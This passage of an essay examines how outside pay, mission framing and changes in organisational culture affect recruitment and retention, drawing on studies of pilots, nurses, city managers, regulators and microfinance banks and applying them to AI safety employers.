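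The motivated-agent model predicts this result for a higher fixed wage, but a raise could still be worthwhile for a safety organisation. Indonesian teachers had secure public jobs, and few employers were trying to hire them away at several times their pay. A safety nonprofit that doubles its salaries should expect the same work from people who would have stayed anyway, so any benefit has to come from people it would otherwise have lost or failed to hire.

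### The mission as the treatment

An employer that cannot afford a raise might try to make staff care more about the work. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2020) tested this with community health workers in Pakistan. Some took part in sessions about the purpose of their health programme, and others could earn bonuses for home visits. The sessions improved performance across several tasks, while the bonuses mainly increased home visits.

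That difference matters in safety research, where an employer can measure only part of the work. Reminding staff of the purpose of their work might also encourage them to investigate odd results without being asked. But many safety researchers already think about that purpose every day, so they may have less to gain from reminders than health workers in a large public programme.

Thinking about purpose can also lead people to leave. In *Meaning at Work* (2025), Ashraf, Bandiera, Minni and Zingales studied a workshop in which white-collar employees of a multinational reflected on what gave their lives meaning and how their jobs fitted in. More low performers left after the workshop, and those who stayed performed better, so the company gained despite the departures.

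The same exercise at a frontier lab could persuade some safety researchers that they are in the right place and others that they should be at a nonprofit. An employer should use it only if it is willing to lose people who decide the job doesn't suit them. Those people may include some of its best researchers, since the most capable safety researchers are not necessarily the ones who agree most with their employer.

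### Crowding out

The trials in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda mostly concern sorting, or which people take a job. Crowding out happens when a person's own motivation falls because someone offers them money. An employer could suffer from either, but better selection can deal only with bad sorting, not with pay weakening the motivation of committed staff.

Economists have proposed several ways this could happen. In a 2003 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a worker who doesn't know how pleasant a task is may take a large reward as a sign that it is unpleasant. In their 2006 model, people do good partly to show others that they are generous, but if they are paid, observers can no longer tell whether they did it for the money.

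Deserranno found evidence against the second explanation in Uganda. Women who said earning respect was the most important feature of a job were equally likely to apply whichever leaflet they saw. The leaflets seem to have worked by changing what people believed about the job, as in the 2003 model. But this evidence concerns applicants, and does not show that women who already did the work would have cared less about it if BRAC had paid them more.

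*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field experiment, did find a change in people who were already involved. Day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. But the fine was small, and it replaced a feeling of obligation to the staff. Raising the salary of a researcher who is already paid does not replace anything similar.

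Field experiments with workers have mostly found little crowding out. In Rwanda, the bonuses improved teaching. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*) and found that financial incentives worked with "limited crowding out", while changes to recruitment had little effect.

The Zambian experiment is a less direct test. The people who had answered the community poster learned only later that the job could lead to a career. This doesn't seem to have driven many of them away, since only 4 percent left during the training year and the group was as likely as the others to stay afterwards. But when they were asked to divide 50 beans among the benefits of the job, the share they gave to serving the community fell from 44 to 37 percent. The drop may just reflect the method, because giving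 more beans to one benefit leaves fewer for the rest. Ashraf and colleagues accept that some lasting loss of motivation could have contributed to the gap in visits.

Crowding out would also have to be very strong for a raise to make people more likely to leave, because the lost mission value would have to exceed the added pay. If a $100,000 raise reduces a researcher's mission value by $30,000, staying is still worth $70,000 more to them than before. The employer gets less retention for its money, but the raise still helps.

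### From public services to AI research

The pay differences in these trials were much smaller than those in AI. The Mexican salaries differed by a third. The highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 30 times the lowest, but it raised expected hourly earnings by only 30 percent. Even Indonesia's doubling of pay is small compared with the pay gap between the UK institute and a frontier lab.

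The trials also changed what the mission-driven employer offered, while the main change in AI safety has been in outside pay. Both affect the pay gap, but only a nonprofit's own raise can change what applicants believe about the nonprofit. The Ugandan result is therefore a reason to be careful about how a raise is presented, but it provides little evidence about the harm done by higher pay at the labs.

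Most people in the recruitment trials had few alternatives. Only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and about half of Zambians with the required education had no paid work. The equal retention in Zambia could mean that ambitious people are loyal or that they had nowhere better to go. A safety researcher with a standing offer from a lab, by contrast, can leave within weeks.

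The size of the Mexican recruitment effect probably doesn't transfer either. Dal Bó and colleagues measured a short-run response to a temporary job, and they note that the effect may shrink once competing employers raise pay. Frontier labs raise pay often. A nonprofit that raised its salaries by a third might not be able to hire 70 percent more people.

The findings on selection seem more likely to apply. Safety employers can often judge ability from published research, code and trial tasks, and they look for people whom labs would also like to hire. The Zambian and Mexican results therefore give them reason to advertise good pay and real career prospects, then choose carefully from the larger number of applicants. Keeping pay low to attract committed people looks like a poor strategy, except perhaps for a new organisation that few people understand and that cannot reliably assess applicants.

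A safety employer could test some of this on its own applicants. It could randomly show each person one of two descriptions of the same job, one emphasising the mission and the other career prospects, and then give everyone full information before they accept. With thousands of visitors to its jobs page, it might learn a good deal about who applies, but it would learn much less about who stays, because a group like METR hires too few people in a year to compare departure rates.

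## Public services and universities when outside pay rose

Airlines, banks and technology companies compete with governments and universities for staff. When these companies raise pay, public employers often cannot match it, because national pay scales, legal caps or public opinion limit what they can offer. These cases are closer to AI safety than the recruitment trials are, since most of the staff already had the job and could earn more elsewhere. But outside pay was not randomly assigned, so economists had to find other ways to separate its effect from those of other changes at the time.

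### Air Force pilots and the airlines

The US Air Force trains pilots whom the major airlines can hire as soon as they leave the service. In the mid-2010s many airline pilots were approaching the compulsory retirement age of 65, and retirements at large airlines were forecast to rise from 924 in 2014 to 2,612 in 2025. New contracts were due to raise airline pilots' pay by about 17 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2018. Mattock, Hosek and colleagues (2016), in *Retaining U.S. Air Force Pilots*, estimated how many pilots the Air Force would lose and what it would cost to keep them.

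They used a dynamic retention model developed at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military. In the model, each pilot decides every year whether to stay. The value of staying is

*g* + *W* + 0.94 × (expected value of the best choice next year) + *s*.

*W* is military pay. *g* is the pilot's taste for service, which resembles mission value but also includes any dislike of hardship and danger. *s* is that year's luck, such as a good posting or a dangerous mission. The remaining term accounts for the pilot's option to choose again in a year, when leaving may look better or worse than it does now. The value of leaving depends in a similar way on civilian pay, any military pension and the option of joining the reserves. The pilot stays or leaves depending on which is worth more.

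The model's estimate of civilian pay starts with what veterans earn in other occupations. The model then adds the extra pay an airline pilot earns over a career, multiplied by the chance that a major airline will hire the person. That chance is about 10 percent when the major airlines hire 1,700 pilots a year, and 50 percent when they hire 3,200.

The Air Force was paying a retention bonus of up to $25,000 a year to pilots who committed to stay for three years, for five years, or until they had served 20 years as aviators. A pilot who signs up gives up the freedom to take a better job before the commitment ends. Mattock and Arkes explain in *The Dynamic Retention Model for Air Force Officers* that an older model used by the Air Force left out the value of this freedom.

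A bonus contract can become much less attractive to a pilot when airline jobs become easier to get, even if airline pay stays the same. Suppose a three-year contract pays a total bonus of $75,000, and being able to leave for an airline in the second or third year would be worth $100,000 to the pilot. If the chance of an airline job is 10 percent in each of those two years, the chance of missing at least one is 19 percent, so signing costs the pilot an average of $19,000. If the chance is 50 percent a year, the average cost is $75,000, which cancels out the whole bonus.

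Mattock and colleagues fitted the model to the careers of officers who joined between 1990 and 2000 by finding the values of taste, luck and the other unknowns that made those careers most likely. They then increased airline hiring and pay in the model and recorded how many simulated pilots left. In the table, the rise in airline pay means the increase beyond growth in military pay.

| Airline hires per year | Chance of being hired | Net rise in airline pay | Change in number of Air Force pilots | Annual bonus needed to prevent the loss |
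|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 40% | 0% | −4.7% | $33,750 |
| 2,900 | 40% | 9% | −6.9% | $38,500 |
| 2,900 | 40% | 13% | −9.6% | $43,000 |
| 3,200 | 50% | 13% | −12.3% | $48,500 |
| 3,800 | 70% | 14% | −18.3% | $62,500 |

If the airlines hired 3,200 pilots a year without raising pay, the Air Force would lose 6.3 percent of its pilots. If the airlines also raised pay by 13 percent, the loss would almost double to 12.3 percent, or nearly 1,600 pilots. The chance of getting the better job therefore matters about as much as the rise in its pay. The same may be true in AI safety. A researcher can ignore a million-dollar salary while labs are hiring few people with their skills, but start to consider it when the labs double their safety teams.

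The Air Force would have to raise its maximum bonus from $25,000 to $48,500 to prevent the loss of 1,600 pilots. A major with 11 years of service earned about $116,000 in 2014 before any special pay, so the increase would raise the major's total pay, including the bonus, by about 17 percent. Pilots who sign contracts would then get a slightly bigger raise than the airlines were giving theirs. Mattock and colleagues put the extra cost at $61 million a year, or roughly $38,000 for each pilot kept. That is more than the $23,500 increase in the bonus, partly because the Air Force would also pay it to people who would have stayed anyway.

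These are simulations, and the full losses would take 30 years to appear. Pilots who joined from 2000 onward typically could not leave until their eleventh year, because they owed the Air Force ten years of service. The pension, which they earn after 20 years, also gives them a reason to stay. In the simulation with 3,200 hires and higher airline pay, the number of pilots with less than 20 years of service falls by 8 percent and the number with more falls by 31 percent. Safety researchers have no comparable service obligation, so an employer could lose them much faster.

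The study provides little evidence about commitment or ability. It has no measure of how good each pilot is. It estimated that pilots barely differed in their taste for active service, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out large differences. In the model, long careers therefore result mostly from pay, the pension and luck. That could be wrong for pilots, and it seems even less suitable for safety researchers, some of whom chose their employer because of its mission.

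The outcome was broadly consistent with the forecast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Retention Questions* reports that the share of eligible fighter pilots who accepted the bonus fell from 47.8 percent in 2015 to 34.4 percent in the first ten months of fiscal 2016, while the share of bomber pilots fell from 57.1 to 38.5 percent. Larger bonuses did not end the shortage. Kruchkow wrote in *Better Models for Specialized Career Fields* during the pandemic that the service was still 2,000 pilots short, despite bonuses of up to $400,000.

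Kruchkow, an Air Force captain, blamed the shortage on the service's failure to understand how pilots make career decisions, and argued that its models rest on wrong assumptions. One of Kruchkow's figures supports this. When the pandemic sharply reduced airline hiring, pilot retention rose only from 46 to 51 percent. Many of the departing pilots probably had other reasons to leave, which a bigger bonus could offset but not remove.

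### Nurses on a national pay scale

Counting departures can miss damage to the service itself. English hospitals provide unusually direct evidence of this damage, because nurses' regulated pay was almost the same across the country while private wages varied widely. Hospitals in expensive areas could not raise nurses' pay to match what better-paying local employers offered.

*Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (Propper and van Reenen, 2010) compares outside wages with deaths among emergency heart attack patients, using several years of data on all English hospitals. Where the outside wage was 10 percent higher, the death rate was about 7 percent higher. That would mean 14 more deaths per 1,000 patients if 200 would otherwise have died. Propper and van Reenen suggest that hospitals in high-wage areas found it harder to attract and keep skilled staff.

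Heart attacks are a good test because patients need skilled care at once and have little choice of hospital. Following the same hospitals over time lets researchers set aside lasting differences between places such as London and the north of England, but it cannot exclude every local change that might affect both wages and health. Researchers also can't tell from the death rates whether the best nurses left first or hospitals were short of nurses of every kind.

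Government AI institutes have a similar problem, except that outside pay differs by occupation rather than by region. The EU AI Office has to hire under the European Commission's general employment rules, which puts it in the position of a hospital in an expensive city. The UK AI Security Institute's technical allowance works like a local pay supplement, raising pay only where the market is strongest.

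Hospitals can detect worse care by counting deaths, but an AI institute that fills its posts with weaker researchers may publish as many evaluations as before while finding fewer dangers. This might go unnoticed until a model that passed the institute's tests did something harmful. To find out sooner, the institute could plant known problems in some test models and check how many its staff find.

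### Pay cuts for Californian city managers

A public employer can also fall behind the market by cutting its own pay. In July 2010 the Los Angeles Times revealed that Bell, a California city of 35,000 people, was paying close to $800,000 a year to its city manager, the professional whom an elected council appoints to run the administration. Within weeks the state required every city to publish what it paid its staff.

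*Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas 2014) compares cities that began disclosing their manager's salary under a new disclosure rule with the 63 percent that had already disclosed it, on their websites or to local newspapers. The rule should have had the most effect in the newly disclosing cities. By 2012, managers' pay there had fallen by about 7 percent relative to managers' pay in the other cities. Most of this drop came from nominal pay cuts, which employers usually avoid.

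The recession does not seem to explain the cuts, because the average pay of other staff did not fall in the newly disclosing cities relative to the rest. Councils cut pay according to the size of the salary, rather than mainly correcting salaries that were excessive for the city. Mas predicted each manager's pay from the city's population, household income and number of employees, and found that pay fell as much where it had been below the prediction as where it had been above. Among newly disclosing cities that had paid their managers more than $200,000 in 2009, 40 percent paid less than that by 2012, compared with 7 percent of similar cities that had disclosed earlier.

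In the three years before the rule, a manager quit or retired in about a quarter of the newly disclosing cities. Disclosure raised that rate by 15 to 18 percentage points, or roughly 75 percent by Mas's estimate. A 1 percent pay cut was therefore associated with about 11 percent more quits, a far stronger response than earlier studies of other workers had found. The increase was concentrated in cities that had paid their managers more than $200,000, which were also the ones that cut pay.

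That figure does not apply directly to a rise in outside pay. A manager whose salary the council cuts after a public outcry may leave out of anger or humiliation, but a researcher whose salary stays the same while labs pay more has not been insulted. Of the managers who left newly disclosing cities after 2009, 41 percent retired, a third moved to a different city or public authority, and 13 percent went to the private sector. Those who became city managers elsewhere in California earned 14 percent more on average than in their old posts. Many therefore seem to have wanted to stay in public service but leave the employer that had cut their pay.

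Mas did not measure whether the most able managers left first, but the cities had trouble replacing those who left. The table covers cities that had paid at least $200,000.

| Replacement of departing managers | Newly disclosing cities, before and after | Other cities, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fill the post | 100 to 153 days | 122 to 109 days |
| New managers who had already run a city or county | 42% to 22% | 44% to 40% |
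| New managers promoted from within | 37.5% to 54% | 42% to 46% |

This comparison covers only 77 cities, and Mas calls it suggestive. New managers were as likely as before to have a master's degree and had as many years in public service, about 22 on average. The main thing they lacked was experience in the top job. An organisation that loses its senior safety researchers could replace them with people who have equally good degrees and still lose the judgement that comes from leading difficult projects.

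The Californian case also shows why governments may hesitate to match commercial pay even when they have the money. Local politicians were under pressure over salaries of $200,000, and a typical frontier-lab researcher earns about five times as much. A minister who approved that much for a civil servant would have to defend it in public. If the government later reversed the pay rise, it might do more harm than a smaller one that lasted. A separate allowance for technical work may be easier to defend, since it gives the government a reason for paying one official more than another.

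### Bank regulators in booms and recessions

The pull of outside pay on bank regulators rises and falls with the economy. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to trace about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. The records cover 25 years and include staff of the Federal Reserve, other federal agencies and state banking departments. They do not include pay, so Lucca and colleagues used the state of the economy and of local banks as a stand-in for the jobs that banks could offer.

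More regulators left for the private sector in booms. The net flow of workers into regulation was higher in states and years when local banks made less money, held more bad loans or failed more often, even with controls for the wider economy. Because the pattern is local, an unrelated national trend is less likely to explain it. But agencies also need more examiners when banks are in trouble, so outside opportunities are only part of the explanation.

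The best-educated regulators stayed for the shortest time because they moved to the private sector sooner. This partly matches the Bond–Glode model, in which higher banking pay draws away the most skilled regulators. But Lucca and colleagues found no significant difference between more and less educated regulators in how strongly their departures responded to the business cycle. Education is a rough measure of skill, so they could have missed an extra loss of the most talented examiners during booms.

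Regulators' careers also became shorter. Of those who started in 1988, 88 percent spent at least three years in regulation, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The real change may be smaller, because someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 may well have left that job off a CV posted online 20 years later. The later group also joined during a financial crisis, when agencies may have needed extra staff for a short time. Even so, regulators moved to and from the private sector less than half as often as private-sector workers changed employers.

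Unlike pilots and nurses, regulators may leave for the companies they oversee, and a regulator who hopes for a job at a bank might go easy on it. If this were common, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when agencies are imposing the harshest penalties. Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more regulators moved at those times, and that many more people joined the agencies. They also cite work by Sumit Agarwal and others, which found that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to move to private employers.

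One explanation is that strict, complicated regulation makes people who understand it more valuable to banks. If so, the danger is that regulators will prefer needlessly complex rules. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot settle whether this happens, or rule out favours in individual cases. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, they also warn that restricting moves to banks could make it harder for agencies to attract and keep the brightest people.

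An AI evaluator could advertise their skill in the same way, by finding a serious flaw in a lab's model. But an examiner who offends one bank can still work for thousands of others, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A researcher who embarrasses one of them may lose a large share of their outside job opportunities, so the reassuring evidence from banking may not apply to AI.

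### AI researchers at universities

Universities have already faced a large rise in AI pay. The pay gaps Akcigit and colleagues found for men imply that industry pay rose from 1.2 times academic pay in the 2000s to 1.7 times in the following decade, a relative rise of about 39 percent. For the best-paid 1 percent, the relative rise between 2001 and 2021 was about 150 percent. The growing share of PhD students in the university figures may inflate the 39 percent estimate, but it can hardly explain the rise among the best paid.

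Companies seem to have especially wanted researchers whose ability others could see. In Miserocchi and colleagues' study, researchers whose papers were accepted by a conference joined big technology firms more often than similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance made their talent easier to notice but cannot have increased it overnight. A safety organisation that encourages staff to publish will attract good applicants but also show competitors whom to hire.

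Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities went on to write about 65 percent fewer papers a year, which means the public sees much less of their work. The total loss depends on how productive the leavers were. If ten of 100 equally productive researchers leave, and each writes 65 percent fewer papers, the group's output falls by 6.5 percent. If those ten had each been writing twice as many papers as their colleagues, it falls by almost 12 percent. Neither figure includes the loss to students whom a departing professor would have taught and supervised. But some of the missing papers may be work that a company uses in its products without publishing, which still has some public value.

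Research resources, as well as pay, draw these researchers away. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories because they have the data, computing power and engineers that the work now requires. A university that matched a lab's salary could still lose a researcher who wanted to study the largest models. So could a safety nonprofit, though researchers who mainly test finished models need much less computing power than those who train them.

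Chesterman and Loy worry most about the shift's effect on outside scrutiny. As the leading models become more secret, universities find it harder to examine or reproduce the systems on which other research depends. They advise universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where knowledge comes from and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than competing with companies at the frontier. The advice is sensible, but judging a frontier model takes many of the same skills as building one, so universities that stop competing for people who can build these models may also struggle to hire people who can judge them.

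Demand for AI workers has also become concentrated in fewer firms. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022, the 10 percent of firms that hired the most took in 73 percent of the AI workers who moved, up from 56 percent in 2010. For other kinds of hiring, the top 10 percent's share was about 83 percent and had hardly changed.

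The firms at the centre of this market change often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by their position in the network of job moves and found that, in the United States, 73 percent of the top tenth in AI stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent outside AI. Their data cover only moves between companies, so they show where AI workers go but not how many came from universities. The findings suggest that a university or nonprofit needs to watch more than one rival's pay. An employer that had set its salaries against those of OpenAI and Google in early 2025 would have had to reconsider them when Meta started bidding that summer.

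### How the pay changes compare with those in AI

The next table compares the cases by how much outside pay rose relative to the public employer's pay. For California, this figure comes from the 7 percent pay cut, which made any given outside salary about 8 percent higher relative to public pay.

| Case | Relative rise in outside pay | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Californian city managers | about 8% | Quits up by about 75% |
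| English nurses | 10% | 7% more deaths after emergency heart attacks |
| Air Force pilots, simulated | 13%, with more airline hiring | 12% fewer pilots in the long run |
| Male AI academics, average | about 39% | Those who left wrote 65% fewer papers |
| Best-paid 1% of AI academics | about 150% | No separate estimate |

Safety researchers at public bodies and nonprofits have probably seen changes like those nearer the bottom of the table. Anthropic's cost per employee in 2026 is almost four times DeepMind's around 2014. If an employer raised its own pay by half over those years, outside pay would have risen by about 150 percent relative to its own, about the same as for the top academics. This comparison is rough because the two companies employ different mixes of people and much of Anthropic's cost is shares.

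The small cases can't be scaled up to predict the effect of a rise that large. If quits rose by 11 percent for every 1 percent relative rise in pay, a 150 percent rise would increase them more than 17-fold, which is impossible when a quarter of the posts already see a departure every three years. Like the estimates from small wage gaps, these figures describe only the people who were already close to leaving.

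Several differences between the jobs suggest a stronger response to outside pay in AI safety. An Air Force pilot owes years of service and is working toward a pension, while most safety researchers have no service obligation or pension to keep them. A pilot who joins an airline can keep serving only in the reserves, but a researcher who joins a lab's safety team can keep doing much of the work they care about. The response could instead be weaker, mainly because some researchers may value preventing a catastrophe far more than most people value a public service job.

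The cases suggest that an employer should act before large numbers of people leave. In California, longer vacancies and less experienced recruits were signs of trouble that a count of filled posts would not have shown. Mattock and colleagues recommended raising the legal cap on pilots' bonuses in advance, without necessarily paying everyone the higher amount, so that the Air Force could respond quickly if airlines hired more than expected. A government AI institute could ask for similar authority over its technical allowance while it still has the staff it wants to keep.

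## Case studies of mission drift and organizational culture

The pilots, nurses and bank regulators worked for employers whose purpose stayed much the same while outside pay rose. An AI organisation can more easily undergo mission drift, a gradual change away from its stated purpose. If its most safety-minded researchers leave, those who remain may have different goals for it, and the resulting change in its work may drive out more of the people who joined for the original purpose.

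### How departures could change an organisation

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's character comes mainly from the kind of people in it. People apply where they expect to fit in, employers hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition, and expected them to make the staff more alike over time.

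The evidence for this is mixed. In *The Homogeneity of Personality Hypothesis*, a 1998 study of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations, Schneider and colleagues found that managers at the same organisation had more similar personalities than chance would produce. That result can't show which of the three steps caused the similarity. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the first step by giving each participant job offers from two organisations and recording which they accepted. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured.

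The economist Albert Hirschman was interested in who leaves first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his example of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The businesses most likely to complain had quickly switched to road transport. Because the government subsidised the railways, managers did not much mind the lost revenue, and the customers who would have put pressure on them had gone.

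A safety researcher who leaves a frontier lab may have as little effect on it as a customer who stops using a railway. The lab loses no sales, and it may even release models sooner with one fewer person asking for tests. The lab would find it harder to ignore the departure of an engineer who improves its models.

Suppose ten employees rate how cautious their lab should be, each giving a different whole number from 1 to 10, and the lab's policy is the average of their ratings, initially 5.5. Employees leave if the policy is at least 3.5 points below their own rating, while those who want less caution always stay. The people at 10 and 9 leave first. That lowers the average to 4.5, so the person at 8, who would have stayed if the other two had, leaves too, and the policy settles at 4.

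Now suppose better outside offers make people less patient, so they leave at a gap of 2.5 points. Three people leave at once and two more follow as the policy changes, until it settles at 3. Higher outside pay has made the lab less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind about the risks.

The example depends heavily on staff opinion deciding the policy. At most labs, executives and investors have more say, and the departure of a cautious researcher may change little. Outside offers can also give critics more influence, because managers have to take their threats to leave seriously. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board resigned. The threat worked, and Altman was back within days, but the staff had used it to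 restore him rather than to make the company more cautious.

### Two microfinance banks in Bolivia

Microfinance banks lend small sums to poor people and have to cover their costs from the interest. They need staff who care about borrowers and also make sure that loans get repaid. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two early microfinance banks in Bolivia, BancoSol (Banco Solidario) and Caja Los Andes. Both grew out of nonprofits in the 1990s and operated under similar regulations.

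BancoSol hired people with experience in social work or commercial banking and expected each group to learn from the other. SSIR's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes politically radical social workers who had not expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded market. The staff split into two camps, and their conflict disrupted the bank's work. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them as microfinance loan officers from the start. It emphasised doing the job well more than the social mission, and had much less internal conflict.

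Battilana and Dorado conclude that such an organisation needs a common identity that balances its two aims, and that early decisions about hiring and training do most to create one. They accept that these policies can only partly reduce the tension between the aims. Training everyone from scratch is slow and expensive, and staff who learn to take pride in efficient lending could forget what the lending was for.

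*Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024), a later comparison of seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian microfinance nonprofits, reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that a culture that reconciles their different aims is a main reason some are more stable than others.

A frontier lab that recruits committed safety researchers for one team and commercial engineers for another is taking BancoSol's approach. It could instead follow Los Andes and train graduates who do not yet belong to either group. This may avoid a conflict between factions, but Los Andes was at first training people for a job that hardly existed elsewhere. A safety organisation that teaches graduates to evaluate large models gives them skills that every frontier lab wants, so it may then lose them to a higher bidder.

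### Technology firms that changed how they treated staff

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) provides better evidence that a change in an organisation's character makes people leave. The researchers interviewed the founders and current chief executives of young technology firms in Silicon Valley and obtained staff turnover figures for 1991 to 1995 from 101 of the firms. Each founder described the employment model they had originally planned. The researchers classified the answers by what was meant to attach people to the firm (affection for it, interesting work or money), how managers would control the work, and whether the firm chose people for their skills, potential or cultural fit.

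Two of the resulting models resemble AI safety employers. Firms with a "commitment" model hired for cultural fit and hoped for a family-like emotional bond, as a small safety nonprofit might. Firms with a "star" model hired elite people for their long-term potential, gave them challenging work and left them largely alone. Founders often took this model from academic science, and it is probably close to how frontier labs have treated their researchers.

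Turnover was higher at firms where the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's. In the simplest version of the analysis, a typical firm whose model had not changed would lose about 7 percent of its staff a year, and one that had changed all three features would lose about 21 percent. At those rates, 75 of 100 employees would remain after four years at the first firm and 39 at the second. Baron and colleagues report a difference of only 3.9 percentage points because they squared the difference between two square roots. Squaring each root before subtracting gives 14 points. The association remained strong when they controlled for the firm's size, age, industry and other factors.

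Long-serving employees seem to have left in the largest numbers. For each feature of the model that had changed, the share of staff who had been there at least five years was 4.6 percentage points lower, even among firms with similar recent turnover. The data fit less well with the alternative explanation, that firms with a new model attracted unsuitable recruits who soon left. Among the 54 firms with enough data, those that lost more staff had slower revenue growth afterwards, which suggests that turnover hurt them.

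The direction of the change also mattered. Firms that abandoned the commitment or star model for an inconsistent mixture had unusually high turnover, while leaving a bureaucratic model seemed to reduce it. Some of these comparisons rest on very few firms. A move from the star model to bureaucracy, perhaps the change an expanding AI lab is most likely to make, was followed by a large increase in turnover, but that result comes from a single company.

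Replacing the chief executive had little effect on turnover once the researchers took changes in the employment model into account. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) went on to examine whether such firms survived and how investors valued them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), a new leader did not by itself significantly raise a firm's chance of failing, which depended instead on whether the original model survived the change. There was a hint that turnover was worse when a founder changed the model and stayed in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that such a founder constantly reminds staff how far the firm has moved from its early promises. Most of Anthropic's founders and some of OpenAI's still hold senior posts.

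One founder in the study, whose biotechnology company had recently gone public, worried about what would motivate people once they could sell their shares. Everyone had worked toward the listing for six years, and a growth target of 25 or 30 percent was a poor substitute. Anthropic's staff will be in that position from spring 2027. Those who joined for the mission will still have something to work for only if they think the company is still pursuing it.

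The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded when each firm's model changed, so high turnover could have come first and led managers to change the model. Baron and colleagues think this unlikely, because interviewees often described changes of culture as divisive and none described one as a response to turnover. A firm that was losing people also seems unlikely to try to keep them by becoming more autocratic, and firms that did become more autocratic had some of the highest turnover. But founders were describing their original intentions several years later and may have misremembered them.

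### Officials who stay and work less well

People who disagree with a new direction do not always leave. The American civil service is a good place to study this because its direction can change overnight when a new president takes office. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched the personnel records of almost two million federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data.

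The party makeup of political appointees, whom an administration can hire and dismiss freely, changed with the president. About 80 percent were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30 percent under George W. Bush and Trump. Among career civil servants, who made up more than 99 percent of the workforce, the share of Democrats barely changed. However, more career senior executives left in the last months of Obama's presidency, and new hires at that level were slightly more likely to share the president's party. The researchers suggest that candidates for these posts may have lucrative alternatives, so they are less willing to serve an administration they dislike.

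To see whether those who stayed worked less well, Spenkuch and colleagues studied 15,000 procurement officers who handled about 1.1 million contracts for services and building works. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party and of another party. On average, contracts cost 18.6 percent more than first agreed. The overrun was about 1 percentage point larger when the officer and the president belonged to different parties, which adds roughly $11,000 to a $1 million contract.

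The difference was 1.8 points for contracts worth at least $25,000 and too small to distinguish from zero for smaller ones. Larger contracts tend to be more complicated and leave more to the officer's judgement. Long contracts also ran later under mismatched officers. The pattern was similar when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama, so it does not seem to depend on one party or one president.

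Mismatched officers did not get more contracts or harder ones, and their chances of promotion were no different. The researchers' preferred explanation is lower morale, which the motivated-agent model predicts when an employer changes its mission after hiring. In 5.6 million responses to a staff survey, officials in groups that probably shared the president's party reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission. This evidence is weaker because the survey was anonymous and did not ask about party, so the researchers had to guess it from each person's sex, minority status and department.

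A difference of 1 percentage point is small, and party membership is a crude measure of whether someone believes in their department's work. Many procurement officers presumably buy the same things under any president. A safety researcher who comes to think their lab treats safety as public relations disagrees with it more directly, and their work depends far more on judgement than a routine purchase does, so the loss of effort could be much greater.

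Civil servants also have reasons to stay that AI researchers lack. They are hard to dismiss, their careers reward long service, and the next election may bring back leaders they agree with. But unvested shares can also keep researchers at a lab, so its retention figures could look good even if some of its safety staff did the minimum.

### How common is drift?

Researchers have studied whether microfinance lenders drop their social mission when it costs them money, mostly by tracking average loan size, since a lender that moves to richer customers makes larger loans. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used data on several hundred lenders over 11 years and found no rise in average loan size across the industry and no general shift toward city customers. But lenders whose average profit rose did tend to make larger loans, so there seems to be some financial pressure to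 drift from the mission.

Average loan size is an imperfect measure of mission drift. It can grow because successful borrowers return for larger loans, which is consistent with the mission. It can also stay the same while a bank raises its interest rates or treats late payers more harshly.

American hospitals that converted from nonprofit or public to for-profit ownership offer a second test, and the two best-known studies disagree. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?*, found that in the first one or two years after conversion, profits rose sharply, staffing fell and more patients died. The harm was much smaller in later years. They found no such decline in quality at hospitals that converted the other way.

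*Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' profit margins improved more. Relative to the other hospitals, their death rates did not rise, and the share of poor and minority patients they treated did not fall.

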